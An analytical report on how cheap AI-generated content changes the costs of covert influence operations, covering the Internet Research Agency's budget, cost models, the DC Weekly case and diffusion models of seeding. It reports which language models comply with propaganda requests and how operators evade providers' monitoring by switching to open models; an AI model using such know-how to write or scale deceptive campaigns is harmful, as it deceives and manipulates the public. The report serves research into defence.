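# How cheap generated content changes the economics of coordinated influence operations

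## The costs an influence operation has to meet

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Governments, political movements and firms for hire run such operations. Typically, the operator invents personas, each with a name, history and voice, and opens social media accounts for them that post, reply and share as if they belonged to independent citizens. Accounts that one operator secretly runs together are called coordinated inauthentic accounts. Until a few years ago, people had to write nearly every post and act out every persona. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, now does much of that work for very little money. How much cheaper this makes influence depends on the operator's other costs.

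### One message and its stages

The fullest record of these costs concerns the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as Americans. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged the company, two related firms and thirteen Russians. One of the company's projects was a set of rallies in the summer of 2016 called "Florida Goes Trump". The charges, reprinted in full in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*, give enough detail to follow the message from the company's staff to the rallies.

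Somebody first had to write the post in the voice of an American conservative. Supervisors at the Agency reviewed their writers' posts for authenticity and sent back corrections. Production cost is the cost of making one usable post, article, image or video. A post that readers spot as foreign is not usable, so the money spent on it is wasted.

The Agency then needed somewhere to post its message. It had a Facebook page called "Being Patriotic", a persona named Matt Skiber, hundreds of email accounts under false names, and the stolen identities of several real Americans. Accounts have to be kept active after they are registered, because a profile with no history or friends is unconvincing.

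To find an audience for the rallies, the Agency bought Facebook advertisements on 4 August 2016 that reached more than 59,000 users in Florida, more than 8,300 of whom clicked through to the page. Staff also wrote, in character, to Trump campaign workers and to local groups, many of which agreed to take part. Distribution cost is all the money and labour that goes into getting content in front of real people, through accounts, advertisements, paid voices or outlets. The aim is reach, the number of distinct real people who see the content. Reach is smaller than a post's view count, because one person can view a post many times and fake accounts can view it without limit.

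The Agency wanted to get people to the rallies on 20 August, not just to be seen. It paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck for the rallies and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

Finally, the operation had to recover when its accounts were blocked. When Facebook blocked one of the Agency's users, the IT department bought new servers and addresses and work began again, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed*. Replacing an account is cheap compared with losing its followers, which wipes out some of the money already spent on distribution.

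A bottleneck is the stage that limits the result of the whole campaign, so savings at other stages change little. Even if the Florida advertisements had cost nothing to write, the number of Floridians who saw them would still have depended on the advertising budget.

### What a saving on content is worth

If production takes a share *s* of an operation's budget and AI cuts the cost of production by a fraction *f*, the budget falls by *s* × *f*. For example, if content is 30% of the budget and AI makes it 70% cheaper, the operator saves 21%. Even if AI makes content free, the operator saves only 30% and still has to pay the other 70%. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer science, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

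Both numbers are easy to get wrong. The share *s* has to be a share of all costs, including rent and replacing blocked accounts. The fraction *f* has to allow for the time people still spend choosing and correcting drafts. The next section covers a cost model for single posts that tries to estimate this time.

An operator could spend the saving on more content. At a 70% discount, the same production budget buys about 3.3 times as many posts. These extend the operation's reach if they go to communities, languages or platforms it could not previously serve, but if they go to the same followers, they only add repetition. The operator could instead spread the saving over every stage and run about 1.27 campaigns for the old price of one, or 1.43 if content were free.

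The rule also assumes that AI cheapens only production. If it cheapens other stages too, those savings add to the total. For example, if keeping the accounts active takes another 30% of the budget and AI halves that cost, the total saving rises from 21% to 36%. All these percentages are illustrative, and real budgets for influence operations seldom become public.

### The Internet Research Agency's budget

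The Agency is the main exception. Prosecutors alleged in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* that it employed hundreds of people, more than eighty of them on the American project by July 2016. By September 2016 its monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or over $1.25 million, but this paid for all of "Project Lakhta", which targeted Russians and several foreign populations as well as Americans. A later case against the project's chief accountant, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), puts the project's actual worldwide spending for 2016 at about $12 million. The accountant's budgets covered advertisements, activists, bloggers, rubbish collection, proxy servers and the development of Twitter accounts.

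The best figures for the American work alone come from RBC, a Russian business outlet. Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) gives RBC's total as $2.3 million, with up to 90 staff. Over two years, about $120,000 of that went to social media promotion and about $80,000 to American activists. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) puts pay on the American desk at $1,400 to $2,100 a month. Ninety people at those rates would cost between $1.5 million and $2.3 million a year, so wages probably made up most of the spending.

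Advertising was a small expense, though it drew most of the early press attention. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* puts it at about $100,000 over two years and compares that with the $1.25 million monthly budget. The two figures differ in scope, because the advertisements targeted Americans while the monthly budget covered all audiences. Promotion was about 5% of RBC's total for American spending.

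The staff's working day suggests that content did not account for nearly all of the Agency's spending, so AI would not have saved it nearly all of that money. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee from a different department, described a quota per shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Fewer than one item in ten was a post. The comments had to be written, but their purpose was to make accounts look active and popular. If they count as production, *s* is close to the whole wage bill, but if they count as distribution, it is only a fraction of that. No published budget divides the staff's hours between the two.

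On paper, this spending bought the Agency a very large audience. By Facebook's estimate, the Agency's advertisements reached 11.4 million people in the United States, which works out at less than a cent per person, though nobody saw roughly a quarter of the advertisements. Unpaid posts reached far more people. About 3.3 million users followed the Agency's pages, and as many as 126 million Americans may have seen its content on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. RBC's figure for 2016 was 30 million people a week.

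The 126 million figure is an upper estimate of how many people the content reached, and Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, argues against treating it as a measure of impact. It leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and it does not adjust for fake accounts that spread the content or for how often each person saw it. Researchers later measured what individual users had been shown, and the section on changing minds covers their results.

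### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed the Breakout Scale because outsiders can see where an operation's messages spread but usually cannot tell what effect they had. Outsiders usually do not know what the operator wanted, they seldom find an operation at its start, and opinion on large subjects changes for many reasons at once. Breakout is the spread of an operation's content beyond its own accounts into real communities, news media or politics. The scale sorts operations into six categories by the extent of that spread.

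| Category | What defines it | Nimmo's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | In 2017 a Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes; within a couple of hours the traffic was back to zero |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several without | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese government network, ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms and drew reactions only from its own accounts |
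| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from an Iranian operation's fake website |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Donald Trump, as a candidate in 2016, repeated a claim about Google that the Russian state outlet Sputnik had promoted |
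| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee, and the leaked emails led its chair to resign |

From Category Four upwards, an operation depends on journalists, celebrities and officials who have their own audiences. Operators put so much effort into approaching these people directly because breakout gives them distribution they do not pay for.

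An operation's category can fall as well as rise. The Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it had dropped to a single platform with limited breakout.

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not its effect on opinion, as one of Nimmo's own cases shows. In May 2016 the Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day and told people they could bring firearms, which put the case in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo defends the rating because an investigator who had found the plan beforehand would have needed to treat it as urgent, but the rating does not mean that the rallies changed anyone's mind.

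*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that seek virality but finds it limited for others. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and treats platform metrics only as steps towards estimating that change. Few investigations of live operations could meet this standard, so most of the evidence on AI and influence operations concerns output and spread, with a smaller and separate body of experiments on persuasion.

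### Two answers

One view is that content was never the constraint. The Agency, using human writers, had already published more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, many of them in Russian. Spamouflage Dragon also posted in volume but had no audience. If operators instead lack attention, trust and durable accounts, AI would lower their costs somewhat and add to their unread posts. The saving would then stay close to *s* × *f*, and operations would climb the Breakout Scale no more often than before.

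The opposing view is that cheap content and automated personas also make it cheaper to reach an audience. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected language models to make operations affordable for new actors and to make expensive tactics, such as tailoring messages to individuals, much cheaper. They also expected operations to become harder to discover, because operators could generate fresh text instead of copying and pasting. These gains go beyond cheaper production. A persona that holds its own conversations does the work of the Agency's commenters, and an account that lasts longer keeps its followers. On this view, small operators should begin to reach audiences that once required a large staff.

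Goldstein and colleagues argue that an operator needs a model to exist, needs reliable access to it, and must then distribute its output and influence the people who see it. Even if the first two requirements cost nothing, the last two would remain. In October 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepted that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question.

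## What AI saves on producing content

How much AI saves on content depends mostly on how long people still spend on each post. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses a cost model to compare paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to check posts drafted by a language model. The difference gives an estimate of *f*, the fraction by which AI cuts production cost.

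### The cost of one post

Without AI, a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w*/*L*. Musser took both figures from press reports about Russian operations. Pay at the Internet Research Agency and at Cyber Front Z, a newer group with apparent links to it, ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while Agency staff who managed Twitter accounts had to post only five or six times an hour.

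With AI, the language model drafts the posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. This brings in three more quantities. The review speed-up, *α*, is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post from scratch. The usable share, *p*, is the proportion of drafts that the operator can post, if need be after a light edit. The inference cost, *IC*, is the price of the computing behind one draft. A usable post then costs

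(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

Dividing by *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, adds the cost of rejected drafts to the cost of the usable ones. If half the drafts are usable, the operator pays for an average of two drafts and two reviews per post.

Because computing costs little next to labour, AI saves money roughly whenever *α* × *p* is greater than 1, where *α* is how many times faster a reviewer works than a writer and *p* is the share of drafts the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer can reject four drafts in five and still break even. A reviewer who spends longer repairing drafts rejects fewer of them but gets through fewer in an hour, so raising *p* this way lowers *α*.

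The best early indication of *p*, the usable share of outputs, comes from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write articles arguing the same points as real propaganda. In an earlier version of the study, 16 of 18 articles were on topic. Musser takes this to mean that 89% were usable, though being on topic is a low standard. The articles became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker spent time editing the prompts or picking the best outputs.

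### Ranges and results

Outsiders do not know the true values for any operation, so Musser used Monte Carlo estimation, drawing each value at random from a plausible range, calculating the result, and repeating this 10,000 times to get an average and a spread.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage *w* | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour | Russian job advertisements and press reports |
| Posts written per hour *L* | 5 to 25 | Press reports on staff quotas |
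| Review speed-up *α* | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI to complete code |
| Inference cost *IC* | $0.0006 to $0.024 a draft | 2023 prices, with a margin for operators who run their own models |

Musser varied *p*, the share of AI drafts that are usable, separately from the randomly drawn parameters. A human-written post costs $0.44 on average, with a range from $0.06 to $1.91. AI becomes cheaper once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. The break-even value of *p* is 1/*α* + *IC* × *L*/*w*. Over Musser's ranges, the first term averages 0.20 and the second adds about 0.04. The 95% interval for the break-even value is 0.12 to 0.51, and nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about *α*.

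With a language model whose drafts are usable three times in four, production cost falls by 67% to 70%. This saves about $3 million over ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates from Twitter's releases that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey posted more than ten million times in total between 2018 and 2021. Some of those posts were automated, such as verses of the Quran, and AI would not make them any cheaper.

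Two of the inputs are questionable. Nobody has measured *α* for propagandists, and checking a line of code is a different job from judging whether a post sounds like it came from a voter in Ohio. Musser also draws wages and output independently, although the reports pair them. Cyber Front Z combined the lowest pay with the highest quota, so each comment cost 6 to 14 cents. The Agency's Twitter staff earned more and posted less, so each post cost 46 cents to $1.91. The $0.44 average falls between these ranges and fits neither kind of work. An operation that mainly produces comments could not save $3 million on ten million of them, because they would have cost at most $1.4 million without AI.

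### The same post at 2023 and 2026 prices

Suppose an operator pays workers $4 an hour, and a worker can write ten posts or review fifty AI drafts in that time. Each draft costs a cent to generate, and three in four are usable. A human-written post then costs $4/10 = $0.40, while a reviewed AI post costs ($4/50 + $0.01)/0.75 = $0.12, a saving of 70%.

Of those 12 cents, nearly 11 go to the reviewer, so cheaper computing since 2023 has changed little for an operator who still reviews every draft. Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, and Musser allows 40 tokens for a post. In November 2026 OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, against $60 for GPT-4 in Musser's paper. Prices for the cheapest models have fallen much further. The cheapest in Musser's comparison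 cost $15 per million, while OpenAI now charges $0.50 for its cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek lists V4 Flash at $0.66 to $1.32 in *Models & Pricing*.

| Method | Labour per post | Computing per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $0.40 | none | $4 million |
| AI drafts, a person reviews (2023) | $0.107 | $0.013 | $1.2 million |
| AI drafts with GPT-6.2 Astra, a person reviews | $0.107 | $0.002 | $1.09 million |
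| GPT-6.2 Astra, no review | none | $0.0016 | $16,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no review | none | $0.00002 | $200 |

The last two rows count only the tokens in the post itself. A 500-token prompt for every draft would raise the totals to about $56,000 and $700. If GPT-6.2 Astra also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each post, billed at the output price, its total would reach about $256,000, still 6% of the wage bill for writing by hand.

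Dropping the reviewer cuts the cost far more than any change in token prices. Lower token prices matter mainly where labour is very cheap. At Cyber Front Z's lowest pay rate, using AI with a reviewer would save about half the cost of a comment if each draft cost a cent to generate, and about 70% at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price.

An operator who skips review posts everything, including the quarter of drafts that a reviewer would have thrown out. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would not accept this, except those that aim to distract, for which the quality of any single post hardly matters. In a fully automated campaign, staff also don't choose which conversations to join or write the prompts. AI agents now do some of that work, as the section on AI companies' reports describes.

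Dropping review saves a modest additional share of the whole budget. In the previous section's example, where content takes 30% of spending, it raises the total saving from 21% to just under 30%.

### What monitoring can add

Companies that sell access to language models can watch how customers use them and cut off those who generate propaganda. Musser models this as a charge on every draft. The detection rate, *λ*, is the chance that the company catches the misuse on any one draft, and the penalty, *P*, is what the operator loses each time. Musser sets the penalty at half an hour to two hours of staff time, or $6.84 on average. The cost of a usable post becomes

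(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *λP*) / *p*

Rejected drafts count too, because the company sees them as well.

If each detection takes up an hour of the operator's time, at $4 an hour, detecting one draft in a thousand raises the cost of a post from 12 cents to about 12.5 cents, and detecting one in a hundred raises it to 17 cents. At about one in nineteen, the AI post costs 40 cents, the same as the human one, and the saving disappears. Musser's average estimate of this break-even rate, at the same usable share, is 4% of drafts, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a plain-language companion article from CSET, Musser concedes that catching one draft in ten would be extremely hard in practice.

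Models that anyone can download put a much lower limit on what monitoring can cost an operator. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the operator's own machines, so an operator will switch to one when monitoring costs more than the commercial model's better output saves. Suppose 75% of the commercial model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the open model's. In the worked example, the open model produces a post for 12.9 cents, and the operator will switch to it if monitoring adds more than 0.9 cents to the commercial model's cost per post. Detecting about one draft in 620 is enough to do that. Over ten million posts, monitoring can cost the operator at most about $86,000, compared with $2.8 million when the only alternative is human writers.

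Musser gives inconsistent figures for this ceiling. One passage puts it below $250,000 when the open model performs 90% as well as the commercial one. Another gives $740,000 for the 75% and 70% case, with an interval reaching $3 million. The published formula cannot produce an average of $740,000, because Musser's mean values give roughly $96,000 and even the most expensive combination in the sampled ranges gives only about $930,000. The figure below $250,000 is therefore more reliable.

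An operator can also pay to improve an open model. Musser estimates that $600 of extra training on propaganda tasks pays for itself after 130,000 to 250,000 posts, compared with using a lightly monitored commercial model. Training a large model from scratch at $4.6 million would take about 410 million posts to repay, so few governments would have reason to do it for this purpose alone. Downloading a model has since become an easier option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that capable models now run on consumer devices, where cloud providers' refusal rules and usage logs do not apply.

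### Which language models comply

Developers can also train a model to refuse, which lowers *p* instead of adding a penalty. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models refuse real propaganda. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, extracts the claims that would do most harm if people believed them, and samples 50 each week. The researchers asked 17 language models from eight companies to turn each claim into social media content, wording the request four ways. A separate AI judge decided whether each response kept the claim at full strength, exaggerated it, softened it or dropped it. The judge agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time.

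Compliance, the share of responses that kept or exaggerated the claim, ranged from 9.0% to 90.7% in the July 2026 results. As a check, the researchers also asked for posts on 50 harmless political facts. The last column below uses the compliance rate as *p* in the worked example and excludes computing costs. The human-written post costs $0.40.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless claims | Implied cost per usable post |
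|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0% | 70% | $0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13.2% | 70% | $0.61 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3% | 88% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5% | 95% | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 61.7% | 96% | $0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66.5% | 91% | $0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78.3% | 97% | $0.10 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7% | 96% | $0.09 |

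Only Anthropic's three models complied less than 25% of the time, the rate at which Musser's average operator breaks even. Models with published weights, such as Gemma, Llama and the Ministral family, complied most of the time, and the smallest Ministral, with three billion parameters, did so 87.9% of the time. An operator who can't use a strict commercial model therefore has cheap alternatives, as Musser assumes in setting a ceiling on monitoring.

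Compliance is only a rough stand-in for *p*. Quelle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the posts, and a post with invented details might embarrass an operator who wants to look credible. The implied costs for the strict models are also too high, since a reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance. All the prompts were in English, where safety training tends to work best. The results also change with each model release. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

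Models may also refuse for reasons other than resistance to propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but wrote posts for only 18% of well-documented claims critical of China. Claude Haiku 4.5 is cautious about political posts in general.

The column of harmless claims may matter more to operators than it first appears, because a covert news site or persona needs a lot of ordinary content around its few false stories, and nearly every model will write that content.

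### A news site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian network that planted false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had already collected almost everything the site had published. *Generative propaganda* (2025) analyses 22,889 of those articles, from April to November 2023.

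Until 20 September 2023 the site copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day it reworded the stories but kept their facts and quotations. Several articles contained stray output from the language model, including descriptions of the slant the operators had asked for and a notice that GPT-3 had generated the text. Other leaks showed that the operators also used AI to score source articles by importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

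After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so Wack and colleagues left those months out of the comparison to avoid exaggerating the increase. The range of subjects also widened. Average entropy, which rises as an article's content spreads more evenly over different topics, went from 0.29 to 0.45. The site could now draw on Fox News and Russian-language state media, because the AI did the translation and added the slant.

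If the operators' budget stayed the same, publishing 2.4 times as many articles means that each one cost 58% less. That is close to what Musser predicts, but the agreement is weak evidence because outsiders don't know the budget and the operators may have changed other things in the same month. AI also replaced copying and pasting, which was already very cheap, rather than the writers it replaces in the cost model. The site gained original text, which a search engine cannot match to a source, and a more convincing imitation of a newsroom. Musser anticipated that comparing cost per post would understate the gain for operators who used to copy.

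Wack and colleagues then tested whether the switch to AI had lowered quality. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The experiment compared AI text with copied partisan news among people paid to read it. The section on changing minds discusses what can be learned about persuasion from such experiments.

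The leaked notes suggest that people checked the articles hastily or not at all, so DC Weekly's case is close to those in the last rows of the price table. Skipping review also helped investigators, who learned from the notes the date of the switch, the name of the model and the operators' instructions.

The study does not measure the site's readership. The site's best-known success was a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts and some members of Congress repeated it. The operators had carefully invented that story, and the thousands of rewritten articles probably served to make the site look like a real news outlet. Soon after the site was exposed, the network opened several similar ones. AI may help most with replacing exposed sites, since it can quickly fill a new one with plausible news.

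### Operators in Taiwan and India

The DC Weekly case covers only one site and one language model. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people about how AI changed political communication around the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India. The interviewees in both countries included fact-checkers, officials and researchers, and those in India also included the consultants, influencers and advertisers who make the content. Much of the Indian material was openly AI-made, such as cartoonish videos praising a candidate, and falls outside the definition of an influence operation. The interviews are still useful here because the people who pay for the work described what they bought AI for.

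AI makes it easier to produce content in other languages. A political consultant from northern India could now work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to send him translations in broken but adequate English. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters into Taiwan's traditional ones had long exposed foreign accounts, and AI removes many of these mistakes. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, suspected certain accounts because they argued fluently in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and in English with Americans at the same time.

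AI also let operators switch to video. Consultants made videos where they would once have used a text message or a picture. Taiwanese fact-checkers saw a similar move from text to video among content farms, which build audiences to sell or to earn advertising money. Fact-checkers find video harder to trace, and most of them still publish their corrections as articles.

Third, coordinated posts became harder to spot. An Indian influencer said that when a group pushes a hashtag with near-identical captions, people notice and call it paid. AI helps avoid this by varying the wording. In Taiwan, the goal was often to crowd out other subjects, and Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic makes a website unusable. An operation with that goal has reason to pay for volume even if none of its posts persuade anyone.

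The cost of a post reflects none of the three gains. In Musser's terms, a multilingual team adds new uses for the same staff, and posts that escape notice keep their accounts running longer, which saves money on distribution. Daepp and colleagues give no prices, so the size of these savings is unknown. Their evidence on Taiwan is also indirect, because they spoke to defenders there, not the people running the campaigns.

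The Indian interviews show that operators kept paying people to post, because such work is cheap in India, and used AI to vary what those people posted. The interviews also support Musser on monitoring, since technically skilled creators avoided the safeguards of commercial services by running open models themselves. A small obstacle could be enough to deter less skilled users. When one voice-cloning service introduced a fee of a dollar a month, Indian fact-checkers saw its use in fakes drop. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to the payment record, which tied each user to a name. Musser's model measures penalties in staff hours, so it leaves out this kind of deterrent.

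### Costs the model leaves out

The risks of arrest and a damaged reputation deter people who operate under their own names. An Indian marketing entrepreneur told Daepp and colleagues that one shady job could end his career, because the industry is small and clients talk. People who run anonymous accounts or work from abroad have much less to lose, so these risks mainly deter domestic campaigns.

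Propagandists may also fail to make the savings that AI offers in theory. Musser speculates that a government office rewarded for the size of its staff would have little reason to shrink it, and that propagandists may prefer a tool that is easy to adopt even when a cheaper one exists. Private firms that sell influence operations have a stronger motive to cut costs, and governments have been hiring more of them.

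The model's largest omission, which Musser states at the outset, is that it covers only the writing of posts. Musser assumes a propaganda outlet that has already paid for its staff and accounts and is deciding whether to add AI. A newcomer would have to pay for them first, and Musser notes that in a campaign run by hand these costs may dwarf the cost of content. If each account posts ten times a day for a year, ten million posts require about 2,740 accounts, all of which have to look like people and stay online. Because platforms look for large networks of false accounts, Musser doubts that even governments could expand their output much further. The $3 million saving doesn't account for the cost of acquiring those accounts, replacing the ones that platforms remove, or finding anyone to read the posts.

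## What diffusion models say about seeding and cascades

Cheaper posts expand an operation's audience only if the extra posts reach new readers or readers share them more often. Diffusion models describe how a message spreads from person to person, so they can be used to work out how much new readers and more frequent sharing would each add to the audience.

### Seeds and the reproduction number

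A seed is a person who receives content directly from the operator, for instance by seeing an advertisement or following a fake account. Seeds may pass the content to others, who may pass it on again. This chain of recipients is a cascade. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further people each recipient passes the content to.

With *n* seeds, the first round of sharing adds *nR* people, the next adds *nR*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the expected reach is

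*n* + *nR* + *nR*² + … = *n*/(1 − *R*)

| *R* | Reach from 100 seeds | Reach from 200 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If *R* is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before, and the message spreads until it runs out of new people.

Doubling the number of seeds always doubles reach, but the effect of doubling *R* depends on its starting value. With 100 seeds, doubling *R* from 0.2 to 0.4 raises reach from 125 to 167, while doubling it from 0.45 to 0.9 raises reach from 182 to 1,000. Doubling *R* increases reach more than doubling the seeds only when *R* starts above one third.

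The formula gives average reach, and actual reach varies more around that average as *R* rises. If the number of people each recipient passes the content to follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then at *R* = 0.5 the 100 seeds reach an average of 200 people, with a standard deviation of 20. At *R* = 0.9 they reach an average of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 300.

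### Buying a big seed

A message with *R* below 1 can still reach more people than the advertiser paid to reach, because some recipients pass it on before it dies out. Marketers used to treat such a message as a failure because they took their idea of "going viral" from epidemics, which usually start with one patient and die out unless *R* exceeds 1. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts and Peretti, 2007) points out that an advertiser can pay to start with an enormous number of people, an approach it calls big-seed marketing.

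A longer version of the article, also titled *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016), gives results for several campaigns that let recipients forward the message.

| Campaign | Seeds | Total | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater, a laundry detergent | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 0.04 |
| Tom's Petition, for gun control | 22,582 | 54,172 | 0.58 |
| Oxygen Network's appeal after Hurricane Katrina | 7,064 | 30,608 | 0.77 |
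| Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post | 30,175 | 218,844 | 0.86 |

Each *R* is 1 minus the ratio of seeds to the final total. The last row counts page views, some of which came from free press coverage, so it probably overstates how much people shared. None of the campaigns had an *R* above 1. The Katrina appeal did best of the forwarding campaigns, helped by a sponsor who gave a dollar for each participant. Some campaigns famous for going viral also had big seeds. Burger King's "subservient chicken" website drew millions of visitors, but a multimillion-dollar television campaign had advertised it.

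The Internet Research Agency's Florida advertisements drew about 8,300 people to its page. If those people had shared the page at the detergent campaign's rate, they would have brought in about 350 more, or about 27,600 more at the Katrina appeal's rate. Either way, the total depends on the 8,300 clicks the Agency paid for.

Judging by the round-by-round figures, seeds also seem to recruit fewer people each than those who come after them. In the detergent campaign, each seed brought in 0.04 people, each person recruited by a friend brought in 0.14, and each of their recruits brought in 0.19. The petition shows the same pattern, with 0.47 in the first round and 0.65 in the next. If each seed recruits only *R*₀ people, where *R*₀ is lower than *R*, reach falls to *n*(1 + *R*₀/(1 − *R*)). With 100 seeds, *R*₀ = 0.1 and *R* = 0.5, that is 120 people instead of 200.

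*Seeding Viral Content*, Liu-Thompkins's study of viral videos, found that campaigns do best when they start with people who have a strong tie to the originator. A newly invented persona has no such ties, so an influence operation's seeds hear from a stranger and probably share less than they would if the message came from a friend. The study also found that better messages need fewer seeds.

Cheap content does not directly add seeds or raise *R*. Extra posts add seeds only if the operator has accounts or advertising that can reach new readers. AI could raise *R* by producing messages that people are more willing to share, and the rest of this section considers several ways that might happen.

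### Choosing where to start

The formula *n*/(1 − *R*) treats every cascade as separate. In a real community, cascades overlap, and two seeds may share most of their friends. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) asked which people an advertiser should pick as seeds when it knows the network. Both of their two models start from a set of "active" people who have adopted the idea.

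In the independent cascade model, each newly active person gets one chance to activate each contact and succeeds with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, somebody with three active contacts becomes active with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The first contact adds ten percentage points, the second nine and the third about eight.

In the linear threshold model, every contact carries a weight, and a person's weights add up to at most 1. Each person has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and becomes active when the combined weight of their active contacts reaches it. For example, someone with four contacts weighted 0.25 each and a threshold of 0.6 becomes active when three of them are active.

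Kempe and colleagues proved that seeds have diminishing returns in both models. Adding a person to a large set of seeds never brings in more new people than adding the same person to a smaller set within it. Their proof for the independent cascade model treats all the coins as tossed before the process starts, so that each link between two people either works or doesn't. Each seed then reaches everyone connected to it through working links, and a group of seeds reaches everyone that at least one of them reaches. If one seed reaches 50 people and another reaches 40, with 30 people in both groups, the second seed adds only ten.

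Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, so no known fast method works for every network. Because of diminishing returns, however, a simple "greedy" method does well. The advertiser picks the best single seed, then repeatedly adds the person who increases reach the most. The resulting set reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many people as the best set, apart from a small error because the advertiser has to estimate reach by simulation.

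"Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network" tested greedy seeding on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship. In the linear threshold model, greedy seeding reached about 18% more people than picking the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than picking the most central ones. Well-connected physicists tend to know each other, so they reach many of the same people. In an independent cascade model with a 10% chance of transmission, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and later seeds added very little. With more than 12 seeds, picking people at random beat picking the best connected.

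For an influence operation, this means that adding a persona in a community it already covers is worth less than adding one somewhere new. The greedy method also requires a map of who influences whom, which cheap writing doesn't provide.

### Influentials and ordinary accounts

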